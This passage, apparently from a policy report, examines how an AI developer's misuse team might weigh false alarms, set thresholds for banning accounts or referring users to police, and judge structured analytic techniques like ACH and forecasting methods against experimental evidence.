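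A controlled experiment avoids that problem. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, some with advice from a computer. In one condition, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). Participants in the second condition trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, but the difference in false alarm rates was also small.

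Other studies found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of how often alarms were false were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who believed false alarms were common were even more likely to take shelter.

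Research on drivers is mixed too. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for the next emergency vehicle, but two false alarms had no greater effect than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

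People may react only to the false alarms they notice, which would reconcile these results. A nurse hears alarms all day and soon finds out which were false, while someone living in a tornado zone hears a few warnings a year and may never learn whether a tornado touched down nearby. Investigators who review flagged accounts are in a similar position to the nurse, so fatigue is probably a serious risk for them. The invented detector's alarms are false 99% of the time, a far higher share than in any of the weather experiments.

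Executives receive far fewer warnings, and there is less evidence about them. The result on drivers moving over for ambulances is weak evidence about executives, but it suggests that a single false alarm could cause most of the harm, as one seems to have done with the Israeli chief of staff in 1973.

Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes it easier to miss real threats. American tornado forecasters have reduced false alarms and now miss more storms and give shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons, one of the economists behind the casualty study, still sees merit in the change because people may take the remaining warnings more seriously.

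An easier remedy is to be open about mistakes. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that transparency from warning agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust. A misuse team could state a probability with each warning and later tell recipients how the case turned out. Someone told that a threat has a 20% chance of being real has less reason to feel misled if it isn't.

### Waiting for certainty

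Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that it is a mistake to plan on waiting for a warning that leaves no room for doubt. People who are tired of false alarms may ask for such warnings. American military planners distinguish ambiguous warning, when preparations for war are visible but could mean something else, from unambiguous warning, when an attack is clearly coming. Copple sat in on a meeting where officers tried for more than 90 minutes to define unambiguous warning, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start.

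A plan that requires an unmistakable sign may never be triggered, because analysts can disagree about any sign. An enemy can also deliberately keep the signs unclear. In 1973 Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to call up its reserves. Egypt defeated that plan by supplying enough contrary evidence to keep the Israelis unsure, so it did not have to hide its army. Shortly before the attack, for example, it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Finally, even a clear sign may come too late to use. Copple's example of a success is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which American and British intelligence predicted three months ahead. But the sign that Copple counts as tactical warning, field hospitals near the border, appeared only days before the invasion.

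Copple therefore wants planners to prepare responses to ambiguous warnings and to base those responses on how ready an adversary is to attack. The decision rule leads to a similar conclusion, because insisting on 99% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm does 99 times as much harm as a miss, which is seldom true of war or serious misuse.

Copple says less about the harm false alarms do. Both main cases, the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor, are disasters, and Copple doesn't estimate how often a country that acted on ambiguous signs would mobilise needlessly. The argument is much more convincing for small preparations than for large ones. For example, a developer that is still unsure whether a pattern is real could draft a new classifier and leave it switched off until the evidence improves.

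Misuse investigators also face opponents who create doubt. An operator can mix hostile requests with ordinary work so that every account has an innocent explanation. If the developer acts only when no innocent explanation remains, the operator can easily avoid enforcement.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI already has different thresholds for different actions. Under the rules that OpenAI published in April 2026, automated systems flag conversations and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user, or pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. (Answering police requests is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026)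 requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.)

OpenAI's test has hardly changed since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard OpenAI had applied to the shooter's account as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The main change, which O'Leary described in the letter to Canada's AI minister, is that OpenAI is now more flexible about what evidence can meet the test.

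"Credible" sets a threshold for probability, but "imminent" adds a condition about time that the decision rule doesn't contain. Waiting is reasonable when an attack is months away and the company can keep watching. But OpenAI aims to ban violent users immediately, and after that it may never see the danger become imminent. It would make more sense to drop the imminence condition for users it is about to ban, or at least to ask whether the risk is likely to become imminent later.

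In late October 2026 OpenAI announced some steps milder than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken ban, so OpenAI can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence.

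OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. Referrals are rare, but without data on their outcomes, outsiders can't tell whether they are too rare.

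OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those dates mean he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200.

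The privacy objection to a lower threshold concerns both people like this man, if he is innocent, and everyone else. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Other advocates warned in The Logic (2026) that efforts to prevent future tragedies could expose intimate conversations. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop confiding in a chatbot, and the developer would then lose some of its best evidence.

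OpenAI has accepted a version of this objection. *Helping people when they need it most* gives the unique privacy of ChatGPT conversations as the reason the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. There would also be too many reports for any police force to respond to usefully, since OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of considering suicide.

The argument for a lower threshold depends on M being large. If a referral might prevent several murders, it can be worth risking the harm of a mistaken referral even when there is only a small chance that the threat is real. The developer may also be the only organisation that has seen the threat. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives after the shooting and said he was disappointed with the company.

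The disagreement depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken referral does. Suppose a killing does 1,000 units of harm and the police can prevent one in five of the killings they hear about in advance, so that M is 200. If a mistaken referral means a short, polite visit and does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is about 0.5%, and 200 referrals are worthwhile even if only one of the people is a real danger. If it means weeks in custody and does 50 units of harm, the threshold is 20%, and at least 40 of the 200 people must be dangerous for the referrals to be worthwhile. OpenAI has users in many countries and doesn't control what the police there do, so it probably needs different thresholds for different countries.

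In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), Geist recommends starting with a law that makes AI companies publish their safety and escalation policies. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act takes a similar approach. Its safety-plan duty would make operators publish their policies and internal statistics but not require them to report incidents, according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

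To judge whether OpenAI's threshold is too high or too low, outsiders would need to know how many cases reached the deeper investigation, how many of those the company referred, and what happened to the people it did and did not refer. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, has not said which figures it will include.

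## Do structured analytic techniques make analysts more accurate?

Any rule for acting on an alarm needs a probability, and when a pattern is new, that probability usually comes from someone's judgment. Intelligence services have tried for decades to improve such judgments with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. If a developer hires former intelligence analysts, they will probably have learned several of these techniques in training and expect to use them.

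Researchers have tested one structured analytic technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), often enough to say that it probably doesn't make analysts more accurate at choosing between explanations. They know much less about the other techniques.

### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). His interest began with the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. Some Americans believed Nosenko was a Soviet plant, and Heuer concluded that they had made too little effort to find other explanations for the events that seemed suspicious. The underlying problem was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Heuer's remedy was to have analysts write down their reasoning and weigh several explanations against each other.

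The techniques were largely optional until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Official reviews partly blamed both on how analysts had reasoned. In 2004 Congress made the techniques compulsory, under the name "alternative analysis", in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Britain and other allies adopted similar reforms.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), sorts the techniques into three types, following an official guide. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit. They include ACH and the key assumptions check, in which analysts list the beliefs an assessment depends on and question each one. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge the prevailing view. Imaginative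 techniques, such as brainstorming and writing alternative scenarios, are meant to produce new ideas.

Testing did not keep up with adoption. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. Heuer saw little need for it. In an online discussion in 2010, Heuer asked whether common sense wasn't enough to show that ACH helped, and doubted that an experiment could reproduce an analyst's real conditions. (This is an odd position for someone whose method consists of testing favourite beliefs against evidence.)

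### How ACH works

Suppose investigators at an AI developer notice 40 new accounts using a model to write affectionate messages to strangers. They think of three explanations: a romance-scam group, an agency that writes messages for its dating clients, and a language class practising conversation.

In ACH, the analyst puts the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates, row by row, how consistent the evidence is with each explanation. Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Each percentage in brackets is the chance of seeing that row's evidence if that column's explanation were true. The percentages are not part of ACH, but the Bayesian calculation below uses them.

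| Evidence | Scam group | Dating agency | Language class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts reuse the same invented life stories | 2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | −1 (20%) |
| The messages ask about the recipients' income | 2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | −2 (10%) |
| Some of the accounts are active at every hour | 2 (80%) | 1 (60%) | −2 (10%) |
| All the accounts opened on the same afternoon | 2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | 2 (80%) |
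| The accounts use university email addresses | −2 (10%) | −1 (20%) | 2 (80%) |
| **ACH total, counting only negative scores** | **−2** | **−1** | **−5** |

The analyst adds up only the negative scores and prefers the explanation with the least against it, which here is the dating agency. The agency wins because the evidence has almost no bearing on it either way, and the four pieces of evidence that strongly support the scam group are not counted.

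Heuer's reason for this rule was that evidence that fits a favourite theory often fits its rivals too, so a long list of supporting facts can be worthless. The rule also borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But Popper's argument is about general claims, and "these accounts belong to a scam group" is a claim about one particular case. The university addresses make it less likely and the reused life stories make it more likely, but neither settles it.

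The analyst also drops evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items, reports how likely each explanation is, and lists indicators to watch for. None of these steps adds the supporting evidence back into the total.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses everything in the table. It also needs a base rate for each explanation. Suppose that when investigators looked into similar groups of accounts in the past, 20% turned out to be scams, 50% agencies and 30% classes. The analyst multiplies each base rate by the chances in that column:

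- Scam group: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0082
- Dating agency: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0038
- Language class: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0004

Dividing each result by their total gives 66% for the scam group, 31% for the agency and 3% for the class. With the invented figures used earlier for the harm from false alarms and misses, 66% is enough to ban the accounts but not to call the police.

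The probability of a scam depends heavily on the base rates. If only 5% of similar groups had been scams and 65% agencies, the same evidence would make a scam 28% likely, which justifies an investigation but not a ban. The ACH totals would be the same with either set of base rates, because the matrix doesn't include them.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under any given explanation. The shared life stories and the shared sign-up date may not be, because both might show only that one person runs all the accounts, and the calculation would then count the same fact twice. ACH has the same weakness. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel (2020) describe in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the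 experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

### A test on fifty British analysts

The most direct test of ACH involved 50 analysts on a training course at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of ACH training and then used the technique on a test case. The rest worked on the case in any way they liked and had the training afterwards.

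The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population, and how common 12 attributes were within each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing. They knew which attributes the man had and could assume all the information was true. The correct probabilities for the four tribes, using Bayes' rule and treating the attributes as independent, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

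The team published the analysts' probabilities in 2018. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) then examined the analysts' written work.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for each tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
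| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how useful each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had a larger average error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If ACH had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The sample was also too small to settle the question. If ACH were as harmful as it appeared, an experiment with 25 people in each group would detect the harm only about a third of the time, and it would be just as likely to miss a benefit of that size.

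Both groups did badly. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points. Ignoring all 12 clues and using the base rates would have given an error of 9.5 points, though it would have meant picking the wrong tribe. With results this poor, the experiment may be better evidence of how hard people find it to combine probabilities than of how well ACH works.

Analysts who used ACH were much less likely to use the base rates, probably because none of its steps mention them. This is a serious drawback for a misuse team, since almost everything it investigates is rare.

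ACH helped the analysts judge which clues were useful. The experimenters asked all the analysts to rate each clue, then compared the ratings with how much the clue actually improved the chance of a correct answer. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without, where 1 would be a perfect match. But analysts who rated the clues better gave more accurate probabilities only in the group that did not use ACH. The experimenters suggest that ACH makes people study each clue closely but gives them only a crude sum for combining the clues.

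That benefit may still be worth having. An investigator who knows which facts would distinguish a scam group from a dating agency can improve the evidence by requesting the right records, instead of only scoring what has already been collected.

The analysts often departed from the technique. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required, while 19 used both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is more sensible. Dhami and colleagues also cite the example of army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after repeated instructions. So the experiment measured the effect of training people in ACH and telling them to use it, which is all an employer can do. Following it perfectly may have a different effect.

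### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Since the man belonged to only one of the four tribes, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. When the experimenters asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%. People seem to inflate each probability when they judge several explanations one at a time.

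This matters when a decision depends on a probability threshold. If an investigator gives a scam group 40% on a list that totals 154%, the group's share is only 26% once the list is rescaled to total 100%. Under the invented costs used earlier, 40% would justify a ban but 26% would not.

After the analysts had finished, the experimenters replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so each one loses five points. The correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, a cut of 35%. When the experimenters also averaged the corrected answers of all 50, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just three analysts' answers.

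These are large improvements from a few minutes of arithmetic, but the case favoured the method because none of the right answers was close to 0% or 100%, so anything that pulled the answers towards the middle made them look better. Even after the correction, an individual analyst's error was slightly larger than if they had written 25% four times. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error of those numbers by a similar amount.

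However, averaging the analysts' answers also made them better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, which averaging random numbers did not do. The analysts therefore had some knowledge that their individual mistakes had obscured. A misuse team could reasonably copy the procedure, though it shouldn't expect to remove 61% of its errors. Three investigators would write down their probabilities separately, and the team would scale each set to add up to 100% and then average the sets.

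### What other experiments found

The tribe problem gave analysts exact numbers, which real investigators seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore used vaguer evidence when they tested ACH on 227 Canadian graduates. The participants judged whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists, using a background check and reports from two informants. The check used words like "likely", and each informant had a reliability rating of the kind intelligence services use.

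The cases had no known right answer, so the experimenters checked whether each participant's judgments were consistent with the probabilities that participant had assigned to the words and ratings before the cases began. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks an informant of unknown reliability is right 55% of the time and a top-rated informant 95% of the time. If the check indicates that the suspect is likely a street artist and an informant of unknown reliability agrees, the probability of a street artist rises to 79%. If a top-rated informant then says that the suspect is a gang member, it falls to 16%.

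Whether or not they used ACH, participants moved away from 50% much less than their own numbers implied they should, by 13 points on average instead of 33. ACH did not make their probabilities add up better or match their final choices more often. The experiment also included pairs of mirror-image cases, for which a consistent person would give mirrored answers. People using ACH missed this consistency by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance.

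Worthless evidence also affected the ACH scores. When a participant considered an informant no better than a coin toss, the informant's claim should have had no effect on which explanation scored better, but it had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable claim. A misuse investigator who enters an anonymous tip in the matrix could easily give it too much weight in the same way, even knowing that it may be nonsense.

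The best evidence that ACH serves its original purpose, reducing confirmation bias, comes from an older experiment. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research corporation what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. (People often cite the study under the name of its co-author Paul Lehner.) Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured two of the three explanations, and the later ones shifted the balance towards the third.

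Participants gave more weight to evidence that agreed with what they already believed, though they recognised contrary evidence as contrary. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias, but only among participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Those who had were less biased to begin with. Even for the beginners, the experiment can't show that ACH led to better answers, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

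Later tests of whether ACH reduces bias were less encouraging. Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the British government teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. According to Karvetski and Mandel, it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. Maegherman and colleagues asked 191 law students to choose which questions to investigate about a suspect. With or without ACH, the students preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for the technique to remove.

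That experiment appears in Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, which also tested the layout of the matrix. Among 161 university staff and students, the usual ACH layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but turning the table on its side so that each explanation had its own row did. Readers can then take in all the evidence about one explanation before going on to the next. This is only one experiment, but a team that already uses these tables could easily try the change. The same researchers found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested didn't show the bias.

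*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) is the most complete assessment and covers six experiments, including the one on the British analysts. It found that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may even harm it, although parts of the technique might help. Wilcox and Mandel advise intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory.

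Mandel helped run three of those six experiments, so the review isn't entirely independent of them. But Lehner's, Whitesmith's and Maegherman's teams didn't find much benefit in their experiments either. A more important limitation is that few of the participants were intelligence analysts. According to a reader's notes on the review, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), three of the experiments included 12, 50 and 7 analysts, and the others included none. The conclusion about working analysts is therefore based on 69 people, most of them beginners.

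However, Artner and colleagues mention a study, published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College, in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy on one problem and had little effect on another. A developer should therefore assume that structured techniques probably don't improve accuracy in general, but may do so for some kinds of problems.

### How a technique can make judgments worse

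In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock challenged the assumption, held by many intelligence professionals, that the techniques can't do any harm even if they are imperfect. According to UT Austin's description of their paper, they question whether the techniques improve analysis when nobody has reliable measures of overcorrection.

Most biases have an opposite. Analysts can be overconfident or underconfident, and can hold on to a theory for too long or drop it too soon. Training usually warns against only one bias in each pair, so it can make the other worse. Suppose an analyst is underconfident, and 85% of the threats they call 70% likely turn out to be real. If a course on the dangers of overconfidence leads them to call those threats 60% likely, their error grows from 15 points to 25, even though everyone involved believes they have become more careful.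 Mandel and a colleague found underconfidence in more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts.

ACH could overcorrect in a similar way. An analyst who counts only the evidence against each explanation may reject the correct one because a single fact doesn't seem to fit, as in the case of the 40 accounts.

The second criticism concerns noise, meaning random differences between judgments of the same evidence. Each step of a technique requires a judgment, so these differences can accumulate over many steps, even though the technique looks objective. Heuer never defined what makes evidence "consistent" with an explanation. One analyst may rate the chance that a scam group would reuse life stories, perhaps 80%, while another rates the chance that accounts reusing life stories belong to a scam group, perhaps 10% if novelists and game designers also reuse them.

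The scoring scale adds further noise. Suppose three investigators agree that five facts count weakly against explanation A and three facts count somewhat more strongly against explanation B. They all give A a total of −5. But each investigator has to decide whether each fact against B deserves −1 or −2, so their totals for B may be −6, −5 and −3. The first investigator then prefers A, the second calls it a tie and the third prefers B, even though they agree about the evidence.

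It is uncertain how much noise the techniques add in practice. Among the British analysts, only one of the 25 who used ACH applied its scoring rule consistently, compared with four of the nine analysts in the other group whose scoring could be checked. But nine is a small number, and those analysts had chosen their own scoring rules, which were presumably easier to follow. The larger Canadian experiment found a much smaller difference in the same direction.

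### The case for the techniques

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the experiments don't resemble intelligence work. Real analysts don't receive a complete list of explanations and exact statistics about each one. They work for weeks with colleagues on incomplete and sometimes deceptive information. The tribe experiment also judged people by the accuracy of their probabilities, although ACH is meant only to rank explanations. (The experimenters did check the rankings, and ACH didn't improve those either.)

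Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one. This isn't entirely convincing, because a table for organising evidence may help only when there is a lot of evidence to organise. The battleship experiment, which had 60 pieces of evidence, came closer to real work and found a benefit only for beginners. But nobody seems to have tested ACH on a case that lasted for weeks.

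The techniques might also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to state their reasoning, challenge assumptions and examine alternatives systematically. Artner and colleagues say the techniques also let readers see how an analyst reached a conclusion, and help groups pinpoint where they disagree.

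A misuse team needs both. If a product head receives a finished table rather than an unexplained judgment of "probably a scam", they can see that the case against the 40 accounts depends heavily on, for example, their hours of activity, and can ask whether the accounts might be in different time zones. If the team turns out to be wrong, it can go back to the table and find the faulty row.

Still, the evidence for these benefits is thin. The British analysts who used ACH were less likely to reach conclusions that followed from their own tables, so a reader who trusted the table would sometimes have misunderstood the analyst. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment on teamwork in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted, and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't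 show whether the groups would have done worse without it.

Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 finished intelligence reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found some use of structured techniques in 18. Those 18 generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes. Most of the others were based on the assumption that current trends would continue, and the reviewers thought some of these would have been more useful if they had covered alternatives.

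This is promising for warning, because surprises are departures from current trends. But many of the 18 documents used alternative scenarios, and an analyst writing several scenarios will naturally describe several outcomes. Analysts may also have chosen these techniques for subjects that were already uncertain. The reviewers didn't check which documents proved correct, and they called their results preliminary.

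The techniques also take time. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts found them too slow, especially for urgent work, though supporters replied that using them could save time later in editing. If a misuse pattern doubles every week, a technique that takes three days would have to improve the decision considerably to be worth the delay.

### Choosing an explanation and noticing a new one

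Nearly all the ACH experiments gave participants a list of possible explanations. The lists contained four tribes, three causes of an explosion, or two kinds of graffiti artist, and the intended answer was always among them. These experiments are relevant to a misuse team choosing between a few candidates it already has. They provide very little evidence about whether ACH would help the team notice a threat that isn't on its list.

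Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) begins by asking the analyst to identify every possible explanation. This might have helped the analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons, since they never considered a general alternative. The study of British analysts didn't test this step, because participants only had to copy four names from a page. Dhami and colleagues mention two small studies, with 27 junior engineers, that counted how many explanations people came up with. Those who used ACH did not consistently do better than those who used two other techniques, but neither study is large enough to settle the question.

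The range of outcomes in the RAND review is more relevant to noticing new threats, but it comes mostly from imaginative techniques such as scenarios. The better ratings of evidence in the British experiment are also relevant, though less directly, because someone who understands which facts fit which explanations should more easily notice a fact that fits none of them.

ACH may have an advantage over the more accurate calculation. For the 40 accounts, Bayes' rule makes a scam group the most likely explanation, at 66%, and an investigator who reads only that figure may stop there. The ACH matrix has a conspicuous −2 beside the university email addresses, which gives the investigator a reason to ask how a scam group got them. The group may have broken into students' email accounts.

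Suppose the team had added this as a fourth explanation, with a base rate of 2% taken from the language class's 30%. If it makes all five pieces of evidence 80% likely, Bayes' rule raises its probability from 2% to 35%, and the probability of an ordinary scam group falls to 43%. Scoring the original three columns could not have produced that result, however accurate the scores were. The fourth explanation also changes what the developer should do. Banning the 40 accounts would leave the scammers in control of the students' email, so somebody would need to warn the university.

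## What does improve forecasts, and does that help with new threats?

Researchers have found several ways to make people's forecasts more accurate, and the evidence for them is much stronger than for ACH. These methods should help a misuse team judge whether a pattern it has noticed will spread, but they help much less with noticing the pattern.

### Four years of tournaments

Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of political, economic and military events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Thousands of forecasters made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*.

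A group called the Good Judgment Project won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments it ran in the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to take a training course or not. The course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from the base rate in similar past cases, to average several estimates when they had them, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Team members discussed their reasons on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

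The tournament used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. Suppose a misuse analyst gives an 80% chance that a second, unconnected group will take up a new scam method by the end of March, and therefore a 20% chance that none will. If a second group does take it up, the score is:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

If none does, the score is:

(0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28

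Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and anyone can get 0.5 by answering 50%. Exaggerating doesn't pay, because the squares punish confident mistakes heavily. An analyst who really believes 80% can expect to average 0.32 by saying so and 0.40 by saying 100%. (Some organisations count only one of the two squares, which halves the score, so it is safest to compare Brier scores only within a single study.)

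These are the average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first week's forecasts matter most to a warning team because they leave time to act. Untrained people working alone did little better that week than someone answering 50% every time. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as those untrained people did in the last week.

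We can't tell from the experiment how much of the superforecasters' lead came from grouping them, because the researchers left none of them in ordinary teams for comparison. Luck probably doesn't explain the lead, since lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters didn't. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

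*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) summarises all four years. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year, a modest gain from a very cheap course. People in teams beat people working alone every year. More than half of the gain from training, teamwork and grouping came from reducing random noise in people's judgments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the course to work mainly by correcting biases.

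The project also combined people's forecasts into a weighted average. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then often moved the result further from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. This adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose one investigator has seen odd payments, another has a tip from a bank, and a third has found matching instructions across accounts. Each began at 50% and now says 70%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it should say about 93%. But if all three have read the same file, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. The superforecasters shared so much information that their averages didn't need the adjustment.

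### How good are real intelligence forecasts?

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. If one new misuse pattern in ten spreads, an analyst who gives every pattern a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which patterns will spread. The analyst also needs resolution, which means giving high probabilities to the patterns that spread and low ones to those that don't. Superforecasters owed much of their lead to better resolution.

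The tournament's volunteers were somewhat overconfident. When they called something certain early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Professional analysts seem to be underconfident, as in the Canadian forecasts mentioned earlier. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that strategic intelligence analysts were more underconfident about the forecasts that mattered more for policy. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, suggests that this may be because analysts are under more pressure to answer for their mistakes.

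Underconfident analysts choose probabilities too close to 50%, so their estimates are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. An underconfident analyst might give a 40% chance of misuse to a group of accounts when 20% of them turn out to be misusing the model, and a 70% chance of danger to a group when 90% turn out to be dangerous. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, the company would then ban accounts it should only investigate, and fail to call the police when it should. A team that keeps records can correct for this. If events it rated 70% likely have happened 90% of the time, it can treat a new estimate of 70% as 90%.

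### Did a prediction market beat the reports?

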